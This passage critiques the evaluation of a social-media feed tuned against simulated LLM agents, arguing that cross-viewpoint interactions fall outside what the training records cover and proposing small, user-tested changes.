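Tuning the feed also makes the problem of changed rules worse. Only 4 per cent of interactions crossed viewpoints under the original feed, but most do under the tuned feed. The tuned feed therefore depends most on how the agents behave in situations that the training records probably cover least.

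Huang and colleagues tuned and evaluated the feed in the same simulated environment, so their evaluation could not reveal these errors. Running the tuned feed with a second set of agents could expose errors specific to the first set, but not errors that both sets share, such as the politeness of models trained as assistants. Operators could also limit the algorithm to small changes to the existing feed, so that the agents mostly face situations that the records cover. They could then test each change on a small group of consenting users and measure toxicity and shifts in opinion directly before allowing the next.
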